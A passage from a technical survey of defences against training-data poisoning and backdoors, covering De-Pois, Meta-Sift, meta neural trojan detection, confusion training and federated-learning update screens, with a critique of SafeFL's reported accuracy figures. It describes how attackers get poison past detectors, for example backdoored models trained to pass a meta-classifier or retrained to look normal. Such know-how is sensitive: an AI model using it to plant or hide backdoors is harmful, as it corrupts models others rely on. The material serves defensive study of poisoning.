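In *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022) attacked the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They altered images to fool both the detector and the classifier it protected. With full access to both networks, they reduced the detector's accuracy to 0.208, so it rejected about one altered image in five. With access only to the networks' outputs, they reduced it to 0.212. Keeping the detector's internals secret therefore gave the detector almost no protection.

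A simpler result in the same paper may be more worrying. Images altered to fool only the classifier reduced the detector's accuracy to 0.35 with full access and 0.32 without it, so most of the loss didn't depend on knowing that De-Pois was there. Anani and colleagues suggest that the detector failed because such heavily altered images were unlike the ones it was trained on.

The alterations were large. In the main results, each pixel could change by up to 0.7. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, this can turn a nearly black pixel light grey. A person would notice, and a simple distance filter might as well. Smaller changes also worked to some extent. Against an attacker with full access and a limit of 0.3, the whole system rejected or correctly classified fewer than 40% of the altered images.

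The experiment covered only MNIST, an easy dataset. Anani and colleagues showed that an attacker can get altered images past De-Pois, but they didn't train a model on the accepted images to see whether they would damage it.

### Poison in the trusted set

De-Pois depends on its trusted samples being clean. When Chen and colleagues mixed poison into them, accuracy and F1 fell by about ten percentage points on average. Adding more poison made little further difference until it exceeded 20% of the trusted set, after which performance dropped quickly.

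Other defences are far more fragile. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five that rely on trusted data by adding a few poisoned samples to each trusted set.

| Defence | Poisoned samples in the trusted set | Measure | With a clean trusted set | With the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which looks for traces of triggers in images | 1 of 100 | True positive rate | 99.95% | 3.1% |
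| Meta neural trojan detection, described below | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers and retrains the model | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, which also removes backdoors by retraining | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net, which gives less weight to mislabelled samples | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

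One bad image in 100 was enough to disable the frequency detector. MW-Net was the most robust, and even with 20 wrong labels it did better than using no defence, which gave an accuracy of 70%.

A defender without a trusted source might try to pick out clean samples from the pool with an ordinary outlier detector. A few hundred samples may be enough, which makes this easier than finding all the poison, but nearly all of them have to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tried five such methods, including spectral signatures, on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. In most settings the selected samples included poison, and some methods did worse than choosing at random.

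To find clean images, the method reconstructed a typical image of each class from a model trained on the whole pool, then selected the real images closest to it. This failed against a backdoor attack called Narcissus, which leaves labels correct. Only a tenth of the attacked class was poisoned, so 100 images chosen at random would have included about ten poisoned ones, but all 100 that the method selected were poisoned. The model had learned the poison as typical of the class, so the synthetic reference image reproduced it.

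### Meta-Sift and newer ways to find clean data

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will make large errors on poison. It looks for a way to divide the pool into two parts so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other:

$$\mathcal{B}^*=\arg\max_{\mathcal{B}}\sum_{z\notin\mathcal{B}}L\big(\theta^*(\mathcal{B}),z\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(\mathcal{B})=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{B}}L(\theta,z)$$

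Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the part of the pool used for training, $\theta^*(\mathcal{B})$ are the resulting parameters and $L$ is the loss on a sample $z$. $\mathcal{B}$ must contain at least half of the pool and the same number of samples from each class.

Suppose a pool of ten scans includes two with wrong labels, and the training part must hold eight. If it holds the eight correctly labeled scans, the model might have a loss of 3 on each of the other two, for a total of 6. If it holds both mislabeled scans and six correctly labeled ones, the two scans left out agree with most of the training data, and their total loss might be only 0.5. The method chooses the first division because its total loss is higher, so the training part contains no mislabeled scans.

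Ten scans allow only 45 such divisions, but no computer could try every division of 50,000 images. Meta-Sift therefore gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1, and a small network learns to set the weights from the samples' losses. Meta-Sift repeats the training five times, each time randomly cropping, rotating, flipping and blurring the images before weighting them. It then averages the weights and selects the highest-weighted samples in each class.

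Zeng and colleagues ran 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and had the method select 1,000 clean images each time. None of the selections contained a poisoned image. The same was true of every attack they tested on three subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Sifting took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, while some competing methods took more than 5,000.

The selected images also worked as a trusted set. With them, meta neural trojan detection reached an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.992 for images known to be clean and 0.473 for images drawn at random from the poisoned pool. Zeng and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to give poison a high weight. The attacks raised the weights, but not enough to get any poison into the top 1,000.

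Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned samples are a minority within each class. In collaborative learning, one contributor may supply most of the samples of a rare disease, and if that contributor is the attacker, the method may select poisoned samples as clean. It is also reliable only for small selections, up to about 5% of the pool. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it favours samples that are consistent and easy to classify. Such samples may be poorly suited to a detector like De-Pois, which needs examples that cover the variation in honest data.

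*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) addresses some of these limits. It is designed for a defender who adapts a pre-trained model that may contain a backdoor, and it selects the most credible 1% of samples in each class. In tests where 10% to 30% of the attacked class was poisoned, the selection included very few poisoned samples for most attacks, but not all.

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) addresses the small size of the selection by aiming for a clean subset with enough information to train the final model, without trying to recover every clean sample. *SAGE* (2026) instead cleans a dataset by judging samples on their similarity to verified examples, which again assumes that someone has checked those examples.

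### Training a detector on simulated attacks

A defender can also simulate many attacks and train a classifier to recognise the results. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this for whole models instead of individual samples. ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor.) In its method, called meta neural trojan detection, the defender trains thousands of small models on its own clean data, half of them normally and half with randomly chosen backdoors. The defender then trains another network, the meta-classifier, to distinguish the two groups.

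To poison an input $x$, the defender applies a random trigger:

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\big),\qquad y'=y_t$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the trigger's pattern, $\alpha$ is its transparency and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants. If a pixel has brightness 0.5 and the trigger has brightness 1.0, a transparency of 0 makes the new pixel 1.0, like part of a white square pasted onto a photograph. A transparency of 0.8 makes it 0.6, which is much harder to see. Pixels outside the mask don't change. For each model, the defender samples a new mask, pattern, transparency and target label, and poisons between 5% and 50% of the training data.

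The meta-classifier doesn't look at the models' parameters. It feeds each model $f_i$ the same ten inputs and examines the outputs. The inputs are themselves synthetic. They start as random noise, and the defender then optimises them together with the meta-classifier's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta,\;x_1,\dots,x_{10}}\;\sum_{i}L\Big(\mathrm{META}\big(f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_{10});\,\theta\big),\;b_i\Big)$$

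The label $b_i$ is 1 if the defender put a backdoor into model $i$ and 0 otherwise. Training therefore finds inputs on which clean and backdoored models behave differently, without learning the real attacker's trigger.

Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 models for each task, using 2% as much data as the original training set. Across nine tests on images, speech, electricity use and film reviews, the average AUROC was above 0.97, and the lowest was 0.89, on film reviews. The simulated poison was important, because a version trained only on clean models, which flagged anything unusual, was much less consistent. Its AUROC was almost 1 on electricity data, but it was no better than guessing on film reviews.

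The simulated triggers were small patches, or faint patterns over the whole input, that always led to one label. Xu and colleagues then tested attacks that differed from these. The table gives AUROC, and its top row shows an attack of the kind used in training.

| What differed from the simulated attacks | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Larger triggers, such as a heart or a watermark | 0.97–1.00 | 0.89–0.98 |
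| A trigger that moves every class to the next one | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attacker changes the model without poisoning its original training data | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Backdoor stays dormant until the user adapts the model | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Defender's clean data come from a different collection | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The detector generalised well to new triggers and new ways of installing them. It did worse when the data or model architecture differed from what the defender had assumed. With a different collection of photographs, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83. When the task was to tell dogs from cats, AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90 for models whose architecture was missing from the simulations, although Xu and colleagues trained fewer models for that test. All the attacks used a recognisable trigger, so the experiments didn't cover poison that targets one particular photograph or simply makes a model less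 accurate.

A coordinator that receives raw samples can apply this method only by training a model on one contributor's samples and testing that model, which requires enough data from that contributor. The result would indicate whether the batch as a whole is suspicious, but not which samples are poisoned.

The simulations took about 14 hours for a small digit classifier, after which testing a model took less than three milliseconds. They would be impractical for a large language model because the defender cannot train thousands of them. An attacker who knows the meta-classifier and its ten inputs can train a backdoored model to pass the test, and this always worked in the experiments. Xu and colleagues responded with a version in which the meta-classifier's parameters are set at random and only the inputs are optimised. Under attack, its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.97.

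### Confusion training

Spectral signatures and activation clustering can fail if a backdoor leaves only faint traces in the model, and some attacks are designed to do this. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, deliberately damage the model in order to bring the poison out. Their method, confusion training, works as follows:

1. Train a model on the suspect pool in the usual way.
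2. Continue training on batches from the pool, and add to each one a batch of trusted samples with random wrong labels. Give the wrongly labelled batch much more weight.
3. Draw new wrong labels at every step, so that the model cannot memorise them.
4. Flag each sample in the pool whose label the damaged model still predicts correctly.

The loss at each step is

$$\ell=\frac{\ell\big(f(\tilde X),\tilde Y\big)+(\lambda-1)\,\ell\big(f(X'),Y^*\big)}{\lambda}$$

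where $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are a batch from the pool with its labels, $X'$ is a batch of trusted samples and $Y^*$ are their random wrong labels. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the wrong labels.

The defender in effect poisons the model a second time, this time to erase its normal knowledge. In the earlier example of the white square, training on random labels removes the model's ability to recognise cats, ships and real aeroplanes. None of the trusted photographs contains a white square, so the model still associates the square with "aeroplane". Its predictions then differ from the labels on most honest photographs but match the labels on the poisoned ones.

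Qi and colleagues repeat the process several times. After each round they set aside the samples with the highest loss, most of which are clean, so the share of poison among the rest grows. The trusted samples don't need labels, because the model from the first step can supply them.

Qi and colleagues compared confusion training with other detectors on 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on a set of traffic signs. For each attack, they tried to use the smallest share of poison that still gave a working backdoor. With 2,000 trusted images, confusion training caught at least 94% of the poison in every attack, with a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. After they removed the detected poison and trained a new model, no attack succeeded on more than 4% of its targets. The older methods often failed. Against one CIFAR-10 attack designed to hide its traces, spectral signatures caught 1% of the poison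 and activation clustering caught none.

The method also worked on larger datasets and other types of data. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, it caught at least 99.5% of the poison and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean images. On 600,000 records used to recognise malicious software, it caught over 99.8% of the poison and wrongly flagged 3% of clean records. A coordinator can clean the pool with a small model, then train a larger one on what remains. Qi and colleagues did this on ImageNet, and the backdoors never worked in the larger model.

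Qi and colleagues also tried attacks that might exploit the method's assumptions. One made the trigger's effect depend on the image's true class, so that erasing the model's normal knowledge might erase the backdoor too. Confusion training still caught 86.6% of the poison. Another used rotation as the trigger, with no artificial pattern added to the image, and the method caught 83.6%. In both cases, fewer than 8% of attacks succeeded after retraining. They note that the method has no mathematical guarantee and that stronger attacks may exist.

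Two of the four model architectures tested often failed, probably because they are harder to train. With 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, the method still caught at least 84% of the poison, but its false positive rate rose as high as 21%. The new models lost little accuracy because plenty of data remained. In collaborative learning, though, the discarded honest samples may come mostly from a few contributors. The model forgets only what the trusted set covers, so the method might flag many scans from a children's hospital if they don't resemble the trusted ones.

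Poison in the trusted set would make the attacker's samples harder to find. If some trusted photographs contained the white square, the random labels would also weaken its link with "aeroplane". Qi and colleagues suggest collecting the trusted set in-house or selecting it with Meta-Sift.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) strengthens the backdoor without using random labels. Models often learn a backdoor more easily than the ordinary task, so poisoned samples tend to have low loss, but their losses overlap too much with those of clean samples for a fixed threshold to separate the two. The method takes the half of the pool with the lowest loss, where poison is more concentrated, and retrains the model on it. Retraining strengthens the backdoor and lowers the poisoned samples' losses further, so the next selection contains an even higher share of poison. The method then uses the resulting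 model as a reference for filtering the whole pool.

This approach depends on the poison being easy to learn, like the backdoored benchmark data in the previous section. Random wrong labels have no shared pattern for a model to learn, so neither confusion training nor this newer method is well suited to detecting them.

### Measuring recall with planted poison

A coordinator rarely knows how much poison a screen has missed. It can estimate this by adding artificial poison to a copy of the pool, running the screen and counting how many planted samples it flags. If the coordinator plants $n$ samples and the screen flags $k$ of them, the estimated true positive rate (also called recall) and its approximate 95% margin of error are

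$$\hat r=\frac{k}{n}\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{(k/n)(1-k/n)}{n}}$$

If the screen flags 180 of 200 planted samples, its estimated detection rate is 90%, give or take 4 percentage points. If it flags 18 of 20, the estimate is the same, but the margin is about 13 points.

Zeng and colleagues ran a test of this kind on people. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poison from a different attack, and hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Three different inspectors examined each set. On average, the inspectors wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images.

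| What the attack changed | Share of poisoned images that inspectors flagged |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 92% |
| Labels and images | 89% |
| Images only | Less than 14% |

The inspectors were good at spotting wrong labels, but when the label was correct and only the image had changed, they did little better than someone flagging a tenth of the images at random. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people might do better with full-size scans, but some attacks make changes that nobody can see at any size.

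These results also show why a single recall figure can be misleading. An inspector who catches 92% of wrong labels and 14% of altered images would have 84% recall on a test with nine wrong labels for every altered image, but 53% on an even mix. A coordinator should therefore report recall separately for each kind of planted poison, and include kinds that its detector was not built for.

The amount of planted poison also affects the results, because confusion training, Meta-Sift and most statistical detectors learn from the pool they are screening. Zeng and colleagues note that rare poison is generally harder to find. A test with 10% poison may therefore overstate how well a screen would do against an attacker who supplies 0.1%. Planting fewer samples is more realistic but makes the estimate less precise. To regain precision, the coordinator can plant a few samples in each of many fresh copies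 of the pool and add up the results, but this requires running the screen on every copy.

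## Testing model updates on synthetic data recovered from the shared model

In federated learning, the coordinator has only the contributors' updates and the shared model built from earlier ones. Because the shared model has learned from every contributor's data, the coordinator can use it to generate synthetic data to test new updates.

In *PDGAN*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed an early defense for federated learning in which the coordinator tests updates on samples generated by a GAN. Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the journal version trains its GAN on an outside dataset. A coordinator with such real data could test the updates on it directly.

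### A generator trained against the shared model

Zafar and colleagues remove the need for outside data by changing what the generator learns from. An ordinary GAN needs real samples to train its discriminator. In their method, the current shared model takes the discriminator's place and its parameters stay fixed. The generator $G$ receives random noise $z$ and a label $y$, and learns to produce inputs that the shared model $D$ assigns to that label:

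$$\min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y}\Big[\ell\big(D(G(z\mid y)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which De-Pois's authenticator also uses for images. It is small when the shared model gives the requested label a high probability. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The coordinator sends the shared model to the contributors. While they train, it trains the generator against the same model.
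2. The generator produces an equal number of samples for each label.
3. The coordinator runs each returned model on these samples and records its accuracy or its loss.
4. It rejects the updates that fail a threshold and averages the rest.

The loss does not reward realism, so the generated images may not be recognisable to a person. Zafar and colleagues accept this because the images only need to fall on the correct side of the shared model's decision boundaries. The score therefore measures agreement with the current shared model, which can differ from accuracy on real data. For example, a children's hospital may receive a lower score because its scans teach the model something new.

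Zafar and colleagues compare several rules for deciding which updates to keep. The simplest is a fixed threshold, such as 80% accuracy. Others use the mean or median of the current round's scores, or split the scores into two groups with k-means and keep the larger group. The paper also reports results for two "mixed" rules, but it does not define them or give the value of the fixed threshold.

Suppose ten hospitals return updates. The eight honest ones score 97%, 97%, 96%, 96%, 95%, 94%, 94% and 93% accuracy on the synthetic scans. A ninth hospital has planted a backdoor and scores 92%. The tenth has swapped its labels and scores 4%. A fixed threshold of 80% rejects only the tenth hospital, as do k-means and a threshold set at the mean, 85.8%. A threshold set at the median, 94.5%, rejects both attackers but also three honest hospitals.

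Without the tenth hospital, the mean would have been 94.9%, and the mean rule would have rejected the backdoored update and three updates from honest hospitals. A crude attacker can therefore protect a subtle one from rejection by lowering the mean.

### Crude attacks and backdoors

Zafar and colleagues tested the method with 100 contributors, who held parts of MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The coordinator picked ten contributors at random in each round, for 100 rounds on the two simpler datasets and 200 on CIFAR-10. Between 10% and 30% of the contributors were malicious, and in each test they all used one of four attacks:

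- **Random noise.** The malicious contributors all add the same random numbers to their parameters.
- **Sign flipping.** Each one reverses the sign of its parameters and multiplies them by five.
- **Label flipping.** Each one trains on data whose labels it has shifted by one, so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 2, and multiplies its update by four.
- **Backdoor.** Each one draws a few short horizontal lines near the corner of images from one class and relabels them as another class. It trains on these images alone, then on a mixture of altered and clean images to restore its ordinary accuracy.

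The fixed threshold caught almost every update from the first three attacks and flagged at most 5% of honest updates. With 30% malicious contributors on MNIST, plain averaging produced models with 10% to 15% accuracy, close to guessing. Four established robust averaging methods, such as taking the median of each parameter, did no better. With the fixed threshold, accuracy was 99%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86% with the fixed threshold and between 10% and 47% with plain averaging.

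The coordinator can easily detect these attacks with any reasonable test data. A network whose parameters all have the wrong sign and five times their correct size can barely classify anything. The multiplication also makes label flipping easier to detect than if the contributor had only trained on wrong labels.

Backdoors were much harder to stop. The table gives the attack success rate after training, for the milder of two degrees of uneven data. (Zafar and colleagues call this setting IID, but their way of dividing the data still gives contributors noticeably different mixes of labels.)

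| Dataset | Malicious contributors | Plain averaging | Fixed threshold | Median rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 91% | 92% | 0% |
| MNIST | 20% | 98% | 99% | 1% |
| MNIST | 30% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 24% | 36% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 83% | 77% | 92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 30% | 29% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 86% | 88% | 97% |
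| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

The fixed threshold was no better than having no screen. It flagged between 0% and 4% of the backdoored updates across all three datasets and both degrees of uneven data. The finished models still classified ordinary MNIST images with 99% accuracy.

### Why trigger-free test data miss backdoors

The synthetic test set almost certainly lacks the trigger that would make a backdoored model misbehave. The generator is designed only to produce inputs that the shared model assigns to the requested class. If the shared model is clean, the trigger has no special effect on it, so nothing steers the generator toward drawing a particular set of lines in a particular corner, and it is very unlikely to draw them by accident.

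Let $\rho$ be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. If a backdoored model $f_b$ gives the same answers as a clean model $f_c$ on every other input, their accuracies on the test set can differ by at most that share:

$$\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(f_b)-\mathrm{acc}(f_c)\,\big| \;\le\; \rho$$

When $\rho$ is zero, the two models get the same score, so no threshold can separate them, whether the test data is synthetic or real. More test images or a more realistic generator would help only if some of the images contained the trigger.

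Real backdoors are rarely this clean, because learning the trigger can slightly disturb a model's other answers. The median rule can detect small disturbances because it compares the updates with one another. On MNIST with 10% malicious contributors, it caught every backdoored update, so these must always have scored in the lower half. But it also flagged 43% of honest updates. This follows from the rule, which flags five of ten updates even when only one contributor is malicious, so at least four of the flagged updates are honest.

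The second phase of the attacker's training restores ordinary accuracy, which is already a step against such detection. On CIFAR-10 this seems to have worked very well. With 10% malicious contributors, the median rule flagged 12% of the backdoored updates and 48% of the honest ones. Of every 100 updates, about 9 backdoored and 47 honest ones would pass, so screening raised the attackers' share of the average from 10% to about 16%. That may explain why the attack success rate rose from 30% to 53%.

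With 30% malicious contributors, the rule flagged 3% of backdoored updates and 61% of honest ones. If flagged updates were removed, backdoored ones would make up about 52% of those averaged. A screen that flags a larger share of honest updates than of malicious ones helps the attacker, and a coordinator that never plants its own test attacks might not notice.

The median rule also failed on MNIST with 30% malicious contributors, partly because they were the majority in some rounds. One of the undefined mixed rules achieved a better balance with 10% malicious contributors, catching every backdoored MNIST update and keeping 90% of honest ones. With 30%, it caught only 8% of backdoored updates.

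### Trajectory matching

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeFL, which recovers synthetic data from the shared model's history instead of its current state. SafeFL uses trajectory matching, a technique from research on compressing datasets. The coordinator keeps the shared models from the early rounds, $w^1, w^2, \dots, w^{\epsilon}$, and looks for a small dataset such that training on it would move the model along the same path.

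Let $X$ be the synthetic inputs and $Y$ their labels. The coordinator repeatedly picks a random starting point $w^{\alpha}$ on the path, trains from there on the synthetic data for $\Delta$ steps, and compares the result with the shared model from $\Delta$ rounds later:

$$\min_{X,\,Y}\; \big\lVert \hat{w} - w^{\alpha+\Delta} \big\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{w} = f(X, Y, w^{\alpha}, \Delta)$$

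The function $f$ stands for the training run. After each comparison, the coordinator uses gradient descent to adjust the inputs and labels so that the distance shrinks. Dou and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 15 and repeat the process 5,000 to 10,000 times to produce a test set of only 100 samples.

Suppose a model with one parameter $w$ predicts $wx$ for an input $x$, and one training step on a sample $(x, y)$ changes $w$ to $w + 0.5\,x\,(y - wx)$. The stored path goes from 2.0 to 2.6. The coordinator starts with the synthetic sample $x = 1$, $y = 2.4$. One training step on it moves $w$ from 2.0 to 2.2, so the squared distance from the target of 2.6 is 0.16. Raising $y$ to 3.2 makes the step end at 2.6.

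The sample $x = 2$, $y = 4.6$ works just as well. Many different datasets can reproduce the same path, so the recovered samples may not resemble the contributors' data. Dou and colleagues say this doesn't matter as long as honest and malicious models behave differently on the samples. In the example, an honest contributor's model with parameter 2.7 has a squared error of 0.25 on the sample $x = 1$, $y = 3.2$, while an attacker's model with parameter −1.0 has a squared error of 17.64.

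SafeFL has two rules for using these errors. Let $l_i$ be the loss of contributor $i$'s model on the synthetic set. The median rule rejects every contributor whose loss is above the median, and gives the others more weight if their loss is lower:

$$r_i = \frac{1/l_i}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{accepted}} 1/l_j}$$

(In the paper, the sum runs over all contributors, including rejected ones. This is probably a mistake, because the weights would then add up to less than one and shrink the model's parameters.) The clustering rule groups the losses with the mean-shift algorithm, which doesn't need the number of groups set in advance, and keeps the largest group. It can therefore accept every contributor when all the losses are similar.

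Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five image datasets, usually with 30% malicious contributors and every contributor taking part in every round. Some attacks were meant to cause general damage. Others planted backdoors and then enlarged the update to give it more influence. In one of these backdoor attacks, the attackers divided the trigger into four parts and gave each part to a different group. Hybrid attacks combined two methods. Dou and colleagues also included an attack they call adaptive, a description examined in a later section.

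In the main reported tests, 94% to 100% of the clustering rule's decisions were correct, and the backdoors succeeded on at most 6% of their targets. When each contributor held images from only three of CIFAR-10's ten classes, at least 92% of decisions were still correct. Against one hybrid attack, increasing the test set from 10 to 150 synthetic samples raised the share of correct decisions from 72% to 98%.

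Contributors sometimes add random noise to their updates to protect their data, and this noise made detection harder. At the highest noise level, the share of correct decisions against one attack fell from 100% to 86%. Few coordinators would want that much noise, because it also reduced the accuracy of a plain averaged model from 85% to 70% without any attack.

SafeFL's success against backdoors is surprising because its test set has no deliberate trigger either. The main reason it succeeded may be that the attackers in the main tests multiplied their updates. This distorts the whole model, and a coordinator can detect the distortion without knowing the trigger. The attackers in Zafar and colleagues' backdoor test instead retrained their models to look normal.

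Enlarged updates may not explain all of these results. Dou and colleagues also tested a clean-label attack based on Narcissus, the backdoor that defeated the reconstructed reference images in the previous section. They report that 100% of the clustering rule's decisions on CIFAR-10 were correct. It is unclear why so few synthetic images, none containing the trigger, would reveal a backdoor planted using correctly labeled data.

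### Checking SafeFL's reported accuracy

Some of the paper's figures cannot be right as described. The median rule flags half of all contributors in every round, as Dou and colleagues themselves write. With 100 contributors, 30 of them malicious, it flags 50. Even if it flags all 30 attackers, it must also flag 20 honest contributors, so at most 80 of its 100 decisions can be correct. In general, if the malicious share is $m$ and no more than half, the highest possible accuracy is

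$$\text{accuracy}_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2} + m$$

The reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 exceed this limit throughout:

| Attack | Malicious contributors | Reported accuracy of the median rule | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Trim attack, for general damage | 10% | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Trim attack | 30% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Trim attack | 40% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Backdoor with enlarged updates | 30% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
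| Attack described as adaptive | 30% | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the main tests with 30% malicious contributors, the median rule's accuracy ranges from 0.87 to 1.00 across the five datasets. SafeFL uses a different screen in the early rounds, but that can't explain the gap between these figures and the limit. Those rounds make up at most 3% of training, and even perfect decisions in them would raise the limit only to about 0.81.

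The error rates that Dou and colleagues report also don't follow their own definitions. They define the false positive rate in the usual way, and the false negative rate as the share of malicious contributors that a method misses. One row of their results, for an older detector called FLDetector, gives an accuracy of 0.70, a false positive rate of 1.00 and a false negative rate of 0.00. Under those definitions, the detector flagged everybody, and with 30% malicious contributors its accuracy would be 0.30. An accuracy of 0.70 fits a detector that flagged nobody.

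The paper's appendix shows that the two error rates are swapped. It reports a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1.00 for the same detector, which is what a detector that accepts every contributor would score if honest contributors counted as the positives. With the rates corrected, SafeFL's clustering rule missed at most 10% of malicious contributors and flagged at most 9% of honest ones in the main results.

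Even with the labels swapped, the reported figures don't match the median rule. With 30% malicious contributors, the rule has to flag at least 20 of every 70 honest ones, or 29%, but the corrected figures never exceed 13%. The experiments may have used a looser threshold than the paper describes, such as a multiple of the median, but the appendix doesn't mention one, and the paper doesn't link to any code that readers could check.

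The clustering rule has no such limit, and its results are possible. But they come from the same experiments and tables, so a coordinator should want an independent replication before relying on them or on the figures for competing methods.

### Reconstructing each update

In *FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), the coordinator takes each update separately and tries to find a small synthetic dataset that would have produced it, rather than testing all the updates on one shared dataset. Xie and colleagues found that such a dataset can approximately reproduce updates from genuine training, but not updates that an attacker has constructed by hand.

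The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the part of the update that the synthetic data cannot reproduce. In the notation used for SafeFL, the idea is roughly

$$e_i = \min_{X_i,\,Y_i}\; \big\lVert f(X_i, Y_i, w^{t}, \Delta) - w_i^{t} \big\rVert_2^2$$

where $w^t$ is the shared model that contributor $i$ received and $w_i^t$ is the model it sent back. The coordinator flags the contributor if $e_i$ exceeds a threshold. If a hospital trained on its scans, a few synthetic scans may push the parameters in much the same direction. If it instead added random noise to a million parameters, no small set of scans is likely to reproduce that noise.

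Because *FedREDefense* judges each update separately, it doesn't need an honest majority or contributors with similar data. A children's hospital may send an update unlike any other, but that update still results from training on scans. Xie and colleagues report that the method filtered out model poisoning on three benchmark datasets, including in tests with very uneven data and many malicious contributors.

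The method tests whether an update could have come from training, so it will probably miss poisoning that only alters the training data. If a hospital swaps its labels and then trains normally, synthetic scans with swapped labels should be able to reproduce its update. The same applies to a backdoor that a contributor plants only by altering its data. The coordinator could check the recovered samples for wrong labels or triggers, but samples from this kind of optimisation may be too abstract to interpret.

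In Dou and colleagues' comparison, between 85% and 99% of the method's decisions were correct against the attack for general damage, depending on the dataset. Against the backdoor with a divided trigger, 75% were correct on CIFAR-10, where flagging nobody would have been correct 70% of the time. When all contributors were honest, the method still flagged between 7% and 26% of them. These results are weak evidence because they come from a competing team and from tables with known errors. The method was also the slowest in the comparison, which is unsurprising because the coordinator has to solve an optimisation problem for each update.

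### The early-round problem

A test set recovered from the shared model can be no more trustworthy than that model. At the start of training, the model may have learned almost nothing, and a few rounds later it may already include poisoned updates.

Suppose attackers dominate the first rounds of training for the scan-reading model and teach it to confuse "tumour" with "no tumour". When the coordinator uses the generator to produce scans with tumours, it gets scans that a sound model would classify as healthy. Honest hospitals' updates then get low scores because their predictions don't match the test labels, while the attackers' updates get high scores. The coordinator rejects the honest updates and accepts the poisoned ones, which strengthens the error and makes the next test set worse.

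A backdoor in the shared model could distort the test in a similar way. If the model has learned that a white square means "aeroplane", a generator trained to produce aeroplanes may be able to lower its loss easily by drawing the square. Some test images would then contain the trigger along with the attacker's label. An update that preserves the backdoor would classify these images as aeroplanes, but an honest participant's update that had begun to erase it might not. Neither paper tests for this, but Zeng and colleagues saw something similar when they reconstructed typical images from a poisoned model and recovered the poison.

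Zafar and colleagues state that they assume a reasonably clean initial model. They suggest training it first with a few trusted contributors, starting from a pre-trained model, or using robust averaging in the first rounds. Their published algorithm does none of these and starts with random parameters.

Each remedy brings back an assumption that the method was meant to avoid. Relying on trusted contributors amounts to relying on a trusted set, and a pre-trained model may have its own backdoor. Robust averaging needs no trusted party, but the paper's results show that it does little against backdoors. When the coordinator took the median of each parameter on MNIST, the attack success rate rose from 19% with 10% malicious contributors to 98% with 20%.

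Zafar and colleagues also measured how much starting without attackers helps. They trained on CIFAR-10 for between 5 and 100 clean rounds, then made 10% of the contributors malicious. Under the median and k-means rules, the backdoor's success rate reached about 60% with 5 or 10 clean rounds and about 20% with 100.

The paper attributes the improvement to a more reliable shared model, which gives the generator better information. This is plausible, but attackers who arrive after 100 of 200 rounds also have less time to plant a backdoor, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. One in five attacks still succeeded after 100 clean rounds.

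For the first 25 or 30 rounds, SafeFL's coordinator groups the updates directly with k-means, averages only the largest group, and stores the result as the next point on the path. This standard statistical screen assumes that most contributors are honest and that their updates resemble one another. Any poison it misses becomes part of the path that the synthetic data must reproduce.

An experiment by Dou and colleagues shows how much depends on this first screen. They replaced k-means with mean-shift in the early rounds and left the later rule unchanged, so any drop in correct decisions must have come from the early rounds. On CIFAR-10, their share fell from 100% to 79% against the attack meant to cause general damage. Against the backdoor with a divided trigger, it fell from 100% to 72%, barely above the 70% that flagging nobody would score.

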